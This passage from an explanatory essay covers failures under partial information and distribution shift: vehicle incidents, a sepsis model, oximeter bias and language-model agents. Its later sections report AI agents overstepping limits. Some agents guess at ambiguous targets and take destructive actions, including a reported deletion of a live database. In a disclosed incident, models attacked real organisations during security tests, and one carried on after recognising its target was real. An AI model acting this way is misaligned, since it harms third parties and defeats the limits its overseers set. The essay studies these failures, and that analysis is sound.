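In other cases, the vehicle's own sensors could not detect the useful information. A camera across the street could have shown the Waymo car in Santa Monica that a child was behind the SUV, and a list of planned closures could have kept Waymo's cars in Phoenix off the closed ramps. Information from these sources counts as observation just as a radar echo does, so these cases support the claim that more information usually helps. However, the cars needed only a particular fact at the right moment, not a complete picture.

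Better sensors would have done little to help Uber's car, which had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, or the Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove off. The 737 MAX already carried the second angle-of-attack vane it needed. Information was missing in the cases of the flooded road and the hidden police officer, but a more cautious choice would have been enough in the first and a longer memory in the second.

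Where the companies finished a remedy for these failures, it was usually new software, and none of the recall remedies described here added a sensor. A company can send out software overnight, while fitting new hardware to thousands of cars is slow and expensive, so the choice of remedy is only limited evidence that the cars had enough sensors. Waymo's failures also come from cars that already have three kinds of sensor. Those sensors have presumably prevented many crashes that never appear in any report, so the failures that remain are mostly ones that more sensing can't fix. A fleet with poorer sensors would probably have more failures like Tesla's.

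## Why do systems fail when conditions change, even if every input still arrives?

What an accurate thermometer reading of 39°C means depends on which diseases are circulating. A model that learned to interpret fevers in a quiet year can misjudge them during an outbreak, even though every sensor works and all the readings arrive. This problem, a kind of distribution shift, differs from degraded input such as glare on a camera, and more complete sensing solves only part of it.

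### What can change

Let X stand for the inputs a model receives and Y for the outcome it predicts. The simplest change is in the inputs. Suppose a clinic starts to see more elderly patients, but an elderly patient with given symptoms is as likely to be ill as before. P(X) changes, while P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* or *X-shift*. It harms a model that learned little about elderly patients because it saw few in training, but not one that had already learned the right probabilities for them.

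The frequency of outcomes can also change, which is called *label shift*. Suppose an alarm goes off for 60% of patients who are ill and 4% of those who aren't. In a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, about 23% of alarms are correct. In a clinic where 6% are ill, about 49% are. An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by 15 in both clinics, so anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the odds with one multiplication.

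Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change in some less orderly way, so that the same symptoms now point to a different probability of illness and no single correction fixes it. Researchers call this *Y|X-shift* or *concept shift*. (Strictly, label shift also changes P(Y | X), as the two clinics show, but it does so in a way that is easy to undo.)

A common cause of Y|X-shift is a variable that nobody recorded. If C is the missing variable, then

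P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, C = c) × P(C = c | X)

The model learns only the left-hand side, an average over the values of C that occurred in training. If those values become more or less common, the average changes, even if the probabilities being averaged stay the same.

### Fever in an outbreak

Suppose a feverish patient has a certain treatable illness with probability 0.8 during an outbreak and 0.2 otherwise. The clinic's records include temperatures but not whether there was an outbreak, and 10% of the feverish patients in the training data came during one. The model therefore learns that a feverish patient has the illness with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. When the clinic starts using the model, 60% of feverish patients come during outbreaks, so the right estimate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

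The clinic treats anyone whose estimated probability of illness is above 0.5, which makes sense if treating a healthy patient is as bad as failing to treat an ill one. The model still outputs 0.26 for patients with a fever, so the clinic treats none of them, although 56% are ill.

| Rule for feverish patients | Wrong decisions when 10% come during outbreaks | Wrong decisions when 60% do |
|---|---|---|
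| Never treat (the old estimate, 0.26) | 26% | 56% |
| Always treat (the updated estimate, 0.56) | 74% | 44% |
| Treat only during outbreaks | 20% | 20% |

Retraining the model on recent patients helps a little, but the clinic then treats everyone and will be wrong 80% of the time once the outbreaks end. Recording whether there is an outbreak works much better, because the model can then output 0.8 during an outbreak and 0.2 otherwise, and its error rate no longer depends on how common outbreaks are. The remaining 20% error is irreducible regret, since only someone who could see the illness itself would avoid those mistakes.

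Recording outbreaks cuts wrong decisions from 56% to 20% in use, but only from 26% to 20% on the training data. An administrator who saw only the training results might reasonably decide that the extra field isn't worth the trouble. Testing a new input on old data can greatly understate its value, because the old data contain too little of the change that makes the input matter.

Now suppose a new, harmless virus arrives that also causes fever, so that during outbreaks only 30% of feverish patients have the treatable illness. The improved model receives the outbreak data but still reports a probability of 0.8. The new virus is in a sense another missing variable, but adding a column for it to the training records wouldn't help. The virus was absent from all of them, so the column would contain only zeros, and no model could learn from it how the virus changes the probabilities. To update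 the model, the clinic needs records from new patients whose diagnoses are known.

The clinic also needs to notice the problem, which may be difficult. If as many patients have fevers as before, the inputs look the same. *Explanation Shift* (2023), a paper on detecting such changes, cites theorems showing that it is impossible in general to predict how much a model has degraded. The clinic has to wait and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

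### How often is the relation to blame?

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues investigated this for tabular data (rows and columns, such as census records) in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Using five datasets on Americans' finances and on traffic, they trained 22 kinds of algorithm on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. They tried each algorithm with 200 different settings, in case poor settings alone caused a failure.

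To separate the two main causes of a fall in accuracy, the researchers looked at the kinds of people or journeys that appear in both places. If a model does worse in the new place on cases with the same recorded details, the relation between those details and the outcome must have changed. The rest of the fall comes from a different mix of cases in the new place. A changed relation was the main cause in 80% of the 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, according to the paper's introduction, or 87% according to its detailed results.

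They chose seven pairs to study closely:

| What the model predicts | Trained on → tested on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share of the fall due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
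| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers built the last pair artificially because they found so few natural cases in which only the inputs had changed. That pair shows that a change in inputs can still do plenty of harm when it occurs.

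Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the changed relations. Their method doesn't show this directly, since it measures only how far a relation moved, but they tested the idea in one case. Their California income model did especially badly in Puerto Rico on graduates in business, education and similar work. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

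That is an impressive result for one extra column, and it shows the same pattern as the fever example in real data. It worked partly because Californians vary a lot in how well they speak English, so the model could learn from California alone how English ability relates to income. But English ability may not fully explain the improvement. Incomes in Puerto Rico are much lower than in California for many reasons, and a model that lowers its estimates for Spanish speakers will do better there even if their English has little to do with their pay. The same column made no significant difference when the researchers tested the California model in South Dakota. Somebody still has to work out which fact is missing for each new place, and collecting every available fact about everyone is an inefficient way to find it.

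Collecting new cases can also help. The researchers gave several models 250 extra records from Puerto Rico, and the models improved more when all 250 came from the group they had been getting wrong than when the records were chosen at random.

More sophisticated algorithms helped much less. Robust methods train a model for the worst case within a range of imagined changes, which doesn't help if the real change is of a different kind. The same researchers later enlarged their study to eight datasets and 45 methods (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, 2023, last revised August 2025). They again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift, and that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

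Poor practice can cause part of the damage. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, a 2025 study of neural networks on tables that change over time, Cai and Ye identified the way researchers split the data for training and checking as a key cause of the networks' decline. Researchers can split the same records differently without collecting more data.

These figures come from tables of economic and traffic data, and they probably overstate the problem for systems that use cameras. A census record leaves out most of what determines a person's income, but a photograph of a bicycle usually contains everything needed to recognise it, wherever it was taken. Liu and colleagues make this point themselves. Medical records are more like census records, since they seldom include how a patient lives or what a doctor was thinking.

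### Everything in view, but too few examples

A system can also observe the whole state and still be unable to interpret it. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are.

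In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the best policy there is to rely on the map without looking through windows. But if its map-reading works on only 80% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows. This can happen even if the map gives complete information and the new zoos don't differ systematically from the old ones, because the robot has seen too few maps to learn to read them all.

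Many ways of reading a map fit the training zoos equally well, so the robot can't tell which is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat the right reading as a hidden part of the state. They suppose that at the start of each attempt, chance picks one of the possible worlds that fit the agent's training, each with the probability that the training gives it. The agent then sees everything except which world it is in. This is a partially observable problem, like the tiger behind the door. They call it an *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty is in the agent's knowledge. They prove that if the agent's starting probabilities are right, its average score in this imagined problem equals its expected score in the new situation.

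The best action under this uncertainty may be one that isn't best in any of the possible worlds. If the robot knew the right way to read the map, it would never look through the windows, and an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen for it. An agent that assumes its training has taught it everything will therefore never learn to do either.

In one simple experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a small picture. It lost a point for each wrong answer and guessed again until it was right. A standard learning method produced an agent that always gave the same answer to the same picture. This was ideal on the training pictures, but when the agent misjudged a new picture, it repeated its wrong answer indefinitely, losing a point each time. Another agent, which had learned the same things but moved to its next most likely answer after each mistake, did much better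 on new pictures.

Remembering earlier mistakes helps an agent even when only two answers are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that tries the likelier answer first and rules it out if it is wrong makes 0.1 mistakes on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without a memory should choose at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means choosing the two answers with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. It then makes 0.9 × (1/0.75 − 1) + 0.1 × (1/0.25 − 1) = 0.6 mistakes on average. An agent that always gives the likelier answer has a one in ten chance of never finishing.

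For harder tasks, the researchers trained four policies, each on a different random sample of training levels from some video games. They penalised each policy for differing greatly from the combination of all four, which kept available any action that at least one policy favoured. With 200 training levels, this method beat a standard one on new levels of three games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard agent got worse on new mazes as training continued, eventually doing worse than when it had moved at random. The new method avoided this. Four policies only crudely represent all the worlds the agent might be in, and results from video games may not apply to cars or hospitals.

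The agent had a complete picture and failed for another reason, which is good evidence that a complete picture is not enough. The failure also shows that methods for acting on partial information, such as remembering what has failed and checking before committing, are still useful when the sensors miss nothing.

### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

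Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published an independent test on about 38,000 hospital stays and found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results elsewhere ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools, as a group, performed worse and less consistently in external tests than in the company's own.

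Epic built the sepsis model on pooled data from three other health organisations, so the relation between patient records and sepsis may well have differed in Michigan. But the 2021 test can't show that this difference caused the model's poor performance there. Other possible explanations are that the model used antibiotic orders as an input and that Epic may have tested it against a different definition of sepsis.

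The arrival of COVID-19 was somewhat like a natural experiment. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, which the hospital paused in April 2020.

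Some of the increase came from a change in who was in hospital. Hospitals cancelled routine surgery, and the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. If everyone who stayed away had been too healthy to set off an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14%. But daily alerts rose to 1,363, so the hospitals also had more patients whom the model scored as likely to have sepsis.

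Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 patients were often dangerously ill. Even correct alerts might have prompted the wrong action, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections. This resembles the fever example, where a new virus changes what staff should do even though the symptoms are real and the records are accurate.

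### Learning from the doctor's suspicions

In 2024, another Michigan study found a different weakness in the same model. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. Doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to detect sepsis). The researchers therefore measured the model's accuracy three times, using fewer of its predictions each time:

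| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does slightly worse than chance. It seems to have learned that patients whose doctors suspect sepsis often have it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such predictions are unlikely to make a difference because the clinicians already suspect sepsis. Some of the decline is probably because the records contain fewer tests and orders early in a stay, which gives the model less information.

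The antibiotic order reaches the model on time and predicts sepsis, but how strongly it does so depends on how readily doctors prescribe antibiotics. If a hospital tells its staff to give antibiotics more freely, the same order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis, even though the disease and the patients have not changed.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients, which directly addresses differences between hospitals. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

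*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so the new version does much more than repeat what doctors already suspect.

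The sepsis model still behaves differently from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan has to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta has to set it at 37, even though both tuned the model locally. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without checking could miss many of its cases. The model did worst in the two systems that each consisted of a single large specialist hospital. Patients there have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after several days in hospital, when it is harder to predict.

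False alarms remain common. At the 60% threshold, between 13% and 26% of the patients the system flagged had sepsis. Even at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the system wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, four out of five flags were false because so few patients developed sepsis.

One problem was a lack of information. Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Faster laboratory results would help them, and better reasoning by the model could not replace those results.

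The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because all four systems had tuned the model. It may also overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted doctors to do both. The researchers doubt that this had much effect, since the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived. They didn't measure whether the new version saved lives.

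*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read case histories based on eight real patients. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis, which many models learn to predict. A model could therefore have every relevant measurement, predict the official onset perfectly, and still identify sepsis later than clinicians would start treating it.

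A model can still perform well after conditions change. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) describes models that were trained on emergency visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested on visits from 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic had begun. The AUROC was still above 0.92. The models relied largely on vital signs, the urgency that staff assigned on arrival and the child's long-term illnesses. Vital signs may be more stable predictors than a doctor's orders because they depend more on the child's body and less on the hospital's habits. But the test used past records, and a model that does well on those can do worse in live use.

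### A normal reading that hides low oxygen

Oxygen saturation was also one of the main inputs to the children's models. Hospitals usually measure it with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, which causes a sensor bias that affects some patients more than others.

In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from patients' arteries at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which doctors would usually find reassuring, the true oxygen level was dangerously low (below 88%) for 11.7% of readings in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In a second set of patients from many other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

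A model that receives only the oxygen reading learns an average of these risks, which depends on the mix of patients. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, Black patients made up 15% of visits at Michigan and 66% at Emory. If the Michigan error rates applied at both, and all other patients had the same risk as White patients, then patients with a reassuring reading would have low oxygen about 4.8% of the time at Michigan and 8.9% at Emory. This is only a rough illustration, but skin tone plays the same role here as the outbreak does in the fever example.

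Recording the missing variable helps less here. Hospitals often record race, which is a crude guide to skin tone, and the oximeter's error also varies among people with equally dark skin. A model given a patient's skin tone could put less weight on the oximeter and prompt a nurse to take a blood sample, but it couldn't work out the patient's true oxygen level from the reading. Wong and colleagues checked the new sepsis model for differences between racial groups and found no major ones beyond what they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. That is somewhat reassuring, but such a check can miss a bias if the same faulty readings also help determine who counts as septic.

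A better oximeter would correct the problem at its source. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test new devices on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. It had previously recommended testing on as few as ten people, only two of whom needed to have dark skin.

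## What goes wrong when language-model agents act on a partial view?

An AI agent that works through software can often check its information by opening a file, repeating a search or asking its user a question. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents often skipped these checks. They also made many errors after they had received the right information.

### What a software agent observes

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools. A program called a *harness* gives the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls the model writes, such as commands or database searches, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The agent therefore observes its prompt, the files it opens, its search results, any notes from earlier conversations and the replies from its tools. Everything else about the task is hidden, including what the user really wants, what the unopened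 files contain and whether a record has changed since the agent read it.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old branch" of a software project, but the project has three old branches (separate lines of work on the code). The agent's observations are the same whichever branch the user has in mind, so this is a case of partial observability, as with the child behind the van. Unlike the car, the agent can ask someone for the missing information, in this case the user.

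The design of the tools also matters. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail in software environments, found that they often explore inefficiently because the facts they need lie just outside what a tool shows. It proposes tools that also show what is next to the agent's current location, and replies that state what an action has changed. An agent that moves to another folder can then read where it is instead of working it out from its earlier commands. (Attackers can also plant text in tool outputs, and very long inputs can make a model less accurate.)

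### Guessing instead of asking

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the object, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The files and the correct action were the same in all 32 versions. The agents could act without confirmation, and a program compared the files and services before and after.

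Ji and colleagues tested five model-harness pairings. The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they needed to, in 27% to 46% of runs. They did exactly the right thing in only 16% to 37%, and in most of the remaining runs they changed nothing. When they did act, they went wrong in 56% to 68% of runs.

The agents' accuracy depended most on how precisely the request identified its target. When the request named the object fully, 68% of the agents' actions were right. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that could mean several objects, only 9% were right. The agents usually picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it. A fuller request would have prevented many of these errors, as would asking the user which object they meant.

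The possible damage had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared or live systems. In the tiger problem, the agent needs to be surer before it opens a door if the penalty is larger. The request included the stakes, but these agents hardly used that information, so more information wouldn't have corrected this error. The damage can be severe. In a 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues cite, an agent working on a test system for the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

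How often an agent asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended about four in ten runs with a question, while DeepSeek V4 did so in fewer than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness but in 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking an explicit option. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, cheap models, so stronger ones might do better.

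Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol, its smaller sibling GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Some of these are still current, and the others were until recently. The researchers took 48 tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. They ran every model in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. These are the averages with the information removed:

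| What the agent did not receive | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is probably the most worrying for a user. Agents without the constraints finished as often as agents with full instructions, so the user would receive completed work with no sign that anything had gone wrong. The test is harsh, though, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules nobody had told them. An agent that can't see a rule or ask about it has no reliable way to follow it, so much of the resulting loss is irreducible regret. Even when the constraints were present but ambiguous, agents kept to them in only 47% of runs.

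The agents could ask questions but rarely did. In three of the harnesses, they asked in about one in ten of the runs with unclear or missing information, and in the fourth, in about one in four. Nobody answered these questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by substituting the results the same agent got with full instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent can usually tell when it has no goal, but nothing in the request shows that a rule is missing. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permissions and limits first.

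In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks and let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. On one set of tool-using tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete tasks when it could not ask, and on 78% when it could. It had solved all of the complete versions, but the researchers had kept only tasks that it and two other models could solve. They had also chosen half of the incomplete versions because agents always failed them without the missing detail, so the size of the drop from complete to incomplete tasks reflects the design. The improvement is better evidence, and it shows that asking helped a lot but did not fully make up for the missing details.

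Asking more often did not always lead to larger gains. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and each gained 32 points. On code repairs, Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and did not improve, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When told that a busy executive would answer, it asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When told that a supervisor was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and the score rose by 25.6 points. On average, each of the extra 142 questions added just under half as much as each of the first 124. A sensible agent would therefore sometimes proceed without asking. All five models in the study now have successors.

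### Relying on facts that have changed

An agent that looked up a share price this morning has an old price this afternoon, but nothing in its text shows this unless the harness supplies the time. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents repeat a lookup when they should. They built more than 1,800 conversations in which an agent had already used a tool and the user returned with a question after a short, medium or long gap. Human judges decided whether the agent should repeat the lookup or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept only the cases in which the judges largely agreed.

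Without timestamps, the agents matched the judges about as often as random guessing would (50%). Cheng and colleagues filled this gap in what the agents observed by adding a timestamp to every message, but most of the errors remained, and the best model still scored below 65%. An agent also has to judge how quickly a fact goes out of date, since an hour matters for a share price but not for the radius of the Earth. Telling the agents to consider the time helped most of them only a little, while training on examples was more promising. The experiment dates from October 2025 and doesn't cover the newest models.

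Records can also change during a task. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which an event disrupts the agent's plan, such as a price change while it is buying the cheapest available flight. In some tasks the change makes success impossible, and the agent should tell the user so. Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, scored highest, at 35%.

Hui and colleagues found three recurring errors: agents acted as though the old state still held, misdiagnosed what had changed, or didn't check that their new plan had worked. Only the first clearly comes from stale information, and the overall score doesn't show how common each error was. Better training appears to help, since a small open model that the researchers trained on corrected examples scored 27%, about twice GPT-5.4-mini's score.

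An agent can rely on an old fact even when it has newer evidence. Suppose a user mentions he cycles to work every day, and months later says he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should work that out. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios like this, with both statements hidden in long records of other conversations.

Each model then answered three kinds of prompt: a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a request worded as if it did (such as one for a maintenance plan for the bicycle he rides every day), and a request that mentioned neither fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested. When the new statement replaced the old one, as when a user moves to another city, it was right on 92% of the direct questions, 30% of the requests worded as if the old fact still held, and 71% of those that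 mentioned neither fact. For indirect conflicts like the broken leg, the figures fell to 69%, 14% and 55%. Gemini averaged 55% overall, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, averaged 16%.

The model had the same information each time, so the drop from 92% to 30% comes from how it used that information. Part of the drop may be politeness, since the user asked for the maintenance plan. But a user who has forgotten to mention a change needs the correction.

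Chao and colleagues also built a memory program that decides, as each new statement arrives, which older facts it overturns. The program raised the small model GPT-4o-mini's score from 9% to 68% on the same conversations. The same researchers designed the program and the test, which may make the result look better than it is. The program did much better at rejecting false assumptions than at using the new facts unprompted, where it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

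*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found the same weakness in agents that use tools. In 55 test episodes, an agent's memory system retrieved the correct, latest value and put it in the text the agent was reading. The agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A better retrieval system barely changed this.

### Planning before looking

The robot in the row of four squares learned where it was by moving and seeing what happened. An agent can use a few actions to learn about any environment it doesn't understand in the same way. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, tested how much this helps. They built text simulations of five tasks, each with a normal version and at least one in which something was hidden or behaved unexpectedly. In one, a robot arm always ended up a fixed distance from where it was told to go. In another, the robot's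 controls were reversed, so "left" moved it right.

Their method, InfoSeeker, prompts a language model to test its assumptions before each plan. The model proposes some trial actions, carries them out, summarises what it learned and only then plans the task. Fang and Ke compared it with three existing methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, AdaPlanner writes its plan as computer code and revises it after feedback, and LLM3 makes a new plan from a record of its earlier attempts. (They ran LLM3 in two versions.) Every method had 100 steps. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the best of the existing methods for each task:

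| What was hidden | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best existing method | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best existing method | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm is miscalibrated | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Robot's controls are reversed | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Paint container may be dirty | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Paint tubes may have wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Contents of a store are unknown, one stack of blocks | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
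| Contents of a store are unknown, several stacks | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

The 74-point gain that Fang and Ke report comes from one task with one model, the robot arm with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaged over the six rows, InfoSeeker beat the best existing method by 28 points with Gemini and by 11 with GPT-4o. It did worse with both models on several stacks of blocks, where the only hidden fact is what the store contains and most of the difficulty probably lies in the long plan that follows.

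When the controls were reversed, InfoSeeker first tried all four directions and noted where the robot went. LLM3 kept ordering the robot forward and then right, and each time it observed the robot go backward and then left. These observations were enough to reveal the fault, so LLM3 failed at inference as well as at gathering evidence. Fang and Ke also tried adding a warning to the existing methods that conditions might be uncertain. On the single stack of blocks, this raised their best result only from 22% to 28%, while InfoSeeker, whose procedure includes a step that makes the model look, reached 62%.

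These simulations are small and were handmade by the same researchers who developed the method. On a travel-planning test made by other researchers, InfoSeeker scored 6.1% and the best alternative 5.6%, which is hardly a difference. Both language models tested are also long out of date. A current model might run such trials without prompting, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

*AM-Bench* gives some newer evidence that searching more isn't enough to make up for unclear or missing context. Agents in that situation processed about 60% more text than they did with full instructions, probably because they were finding and comparing possible data sources. Their success rate still fell from 76.5% to between 19% and 28%.

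### Treating an assumption as an observation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six in which a model had reached real organisations instead.

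Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, and neither company knew they were online. The prompt also set no limits on where a model could search. The statement about internet access was definite but wrong, like the database entry for the school in Minab, and the models treated it as something they had observed.

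A realistic-looking target was weak evidence against the prompt, because such tests often include realistic details. But each model met stronger signs, and the three responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
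- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then talked itself out of this. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations that certified its connections, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that somebody had staged them. When real computers began running its code, it decided that they were scripted parts of the test. The code ran on 15 real systems.
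- An unreleased research model also assumed that everything it reached was simulated. After it had broken into one company's application, it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people read it. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' goals and values. It also writes that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to fell below the standard Anthropic wants. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 is more recent.

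### Information, inference or limits?

Accurate information might have prevented some of the harm. Mythos 5 had written that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, so a prompt that truthfully described the connection might well have stopped it. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly listed which systems they could attack, but it reports no test of either change. Accurate information was not enough to stop Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real but drew the wrong conclusion about what it was allowed to do and carried on.

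Better inference would have helped Mythos 5, which had enough evidence to doubt the prompt. It explained away each sign that the network was real separately and never reconsidered its first conclusion. It also didn't need to be sure the network was real before stopping. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that the network is real and sees a sign that is fifteen times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. The chance rises to about 13%. If attacking a real company is twenty times as bad as failing the exercise, the model should stop whenever the chance is above about 5%, but a model that acts on whichever explanation is more likely will carry on.

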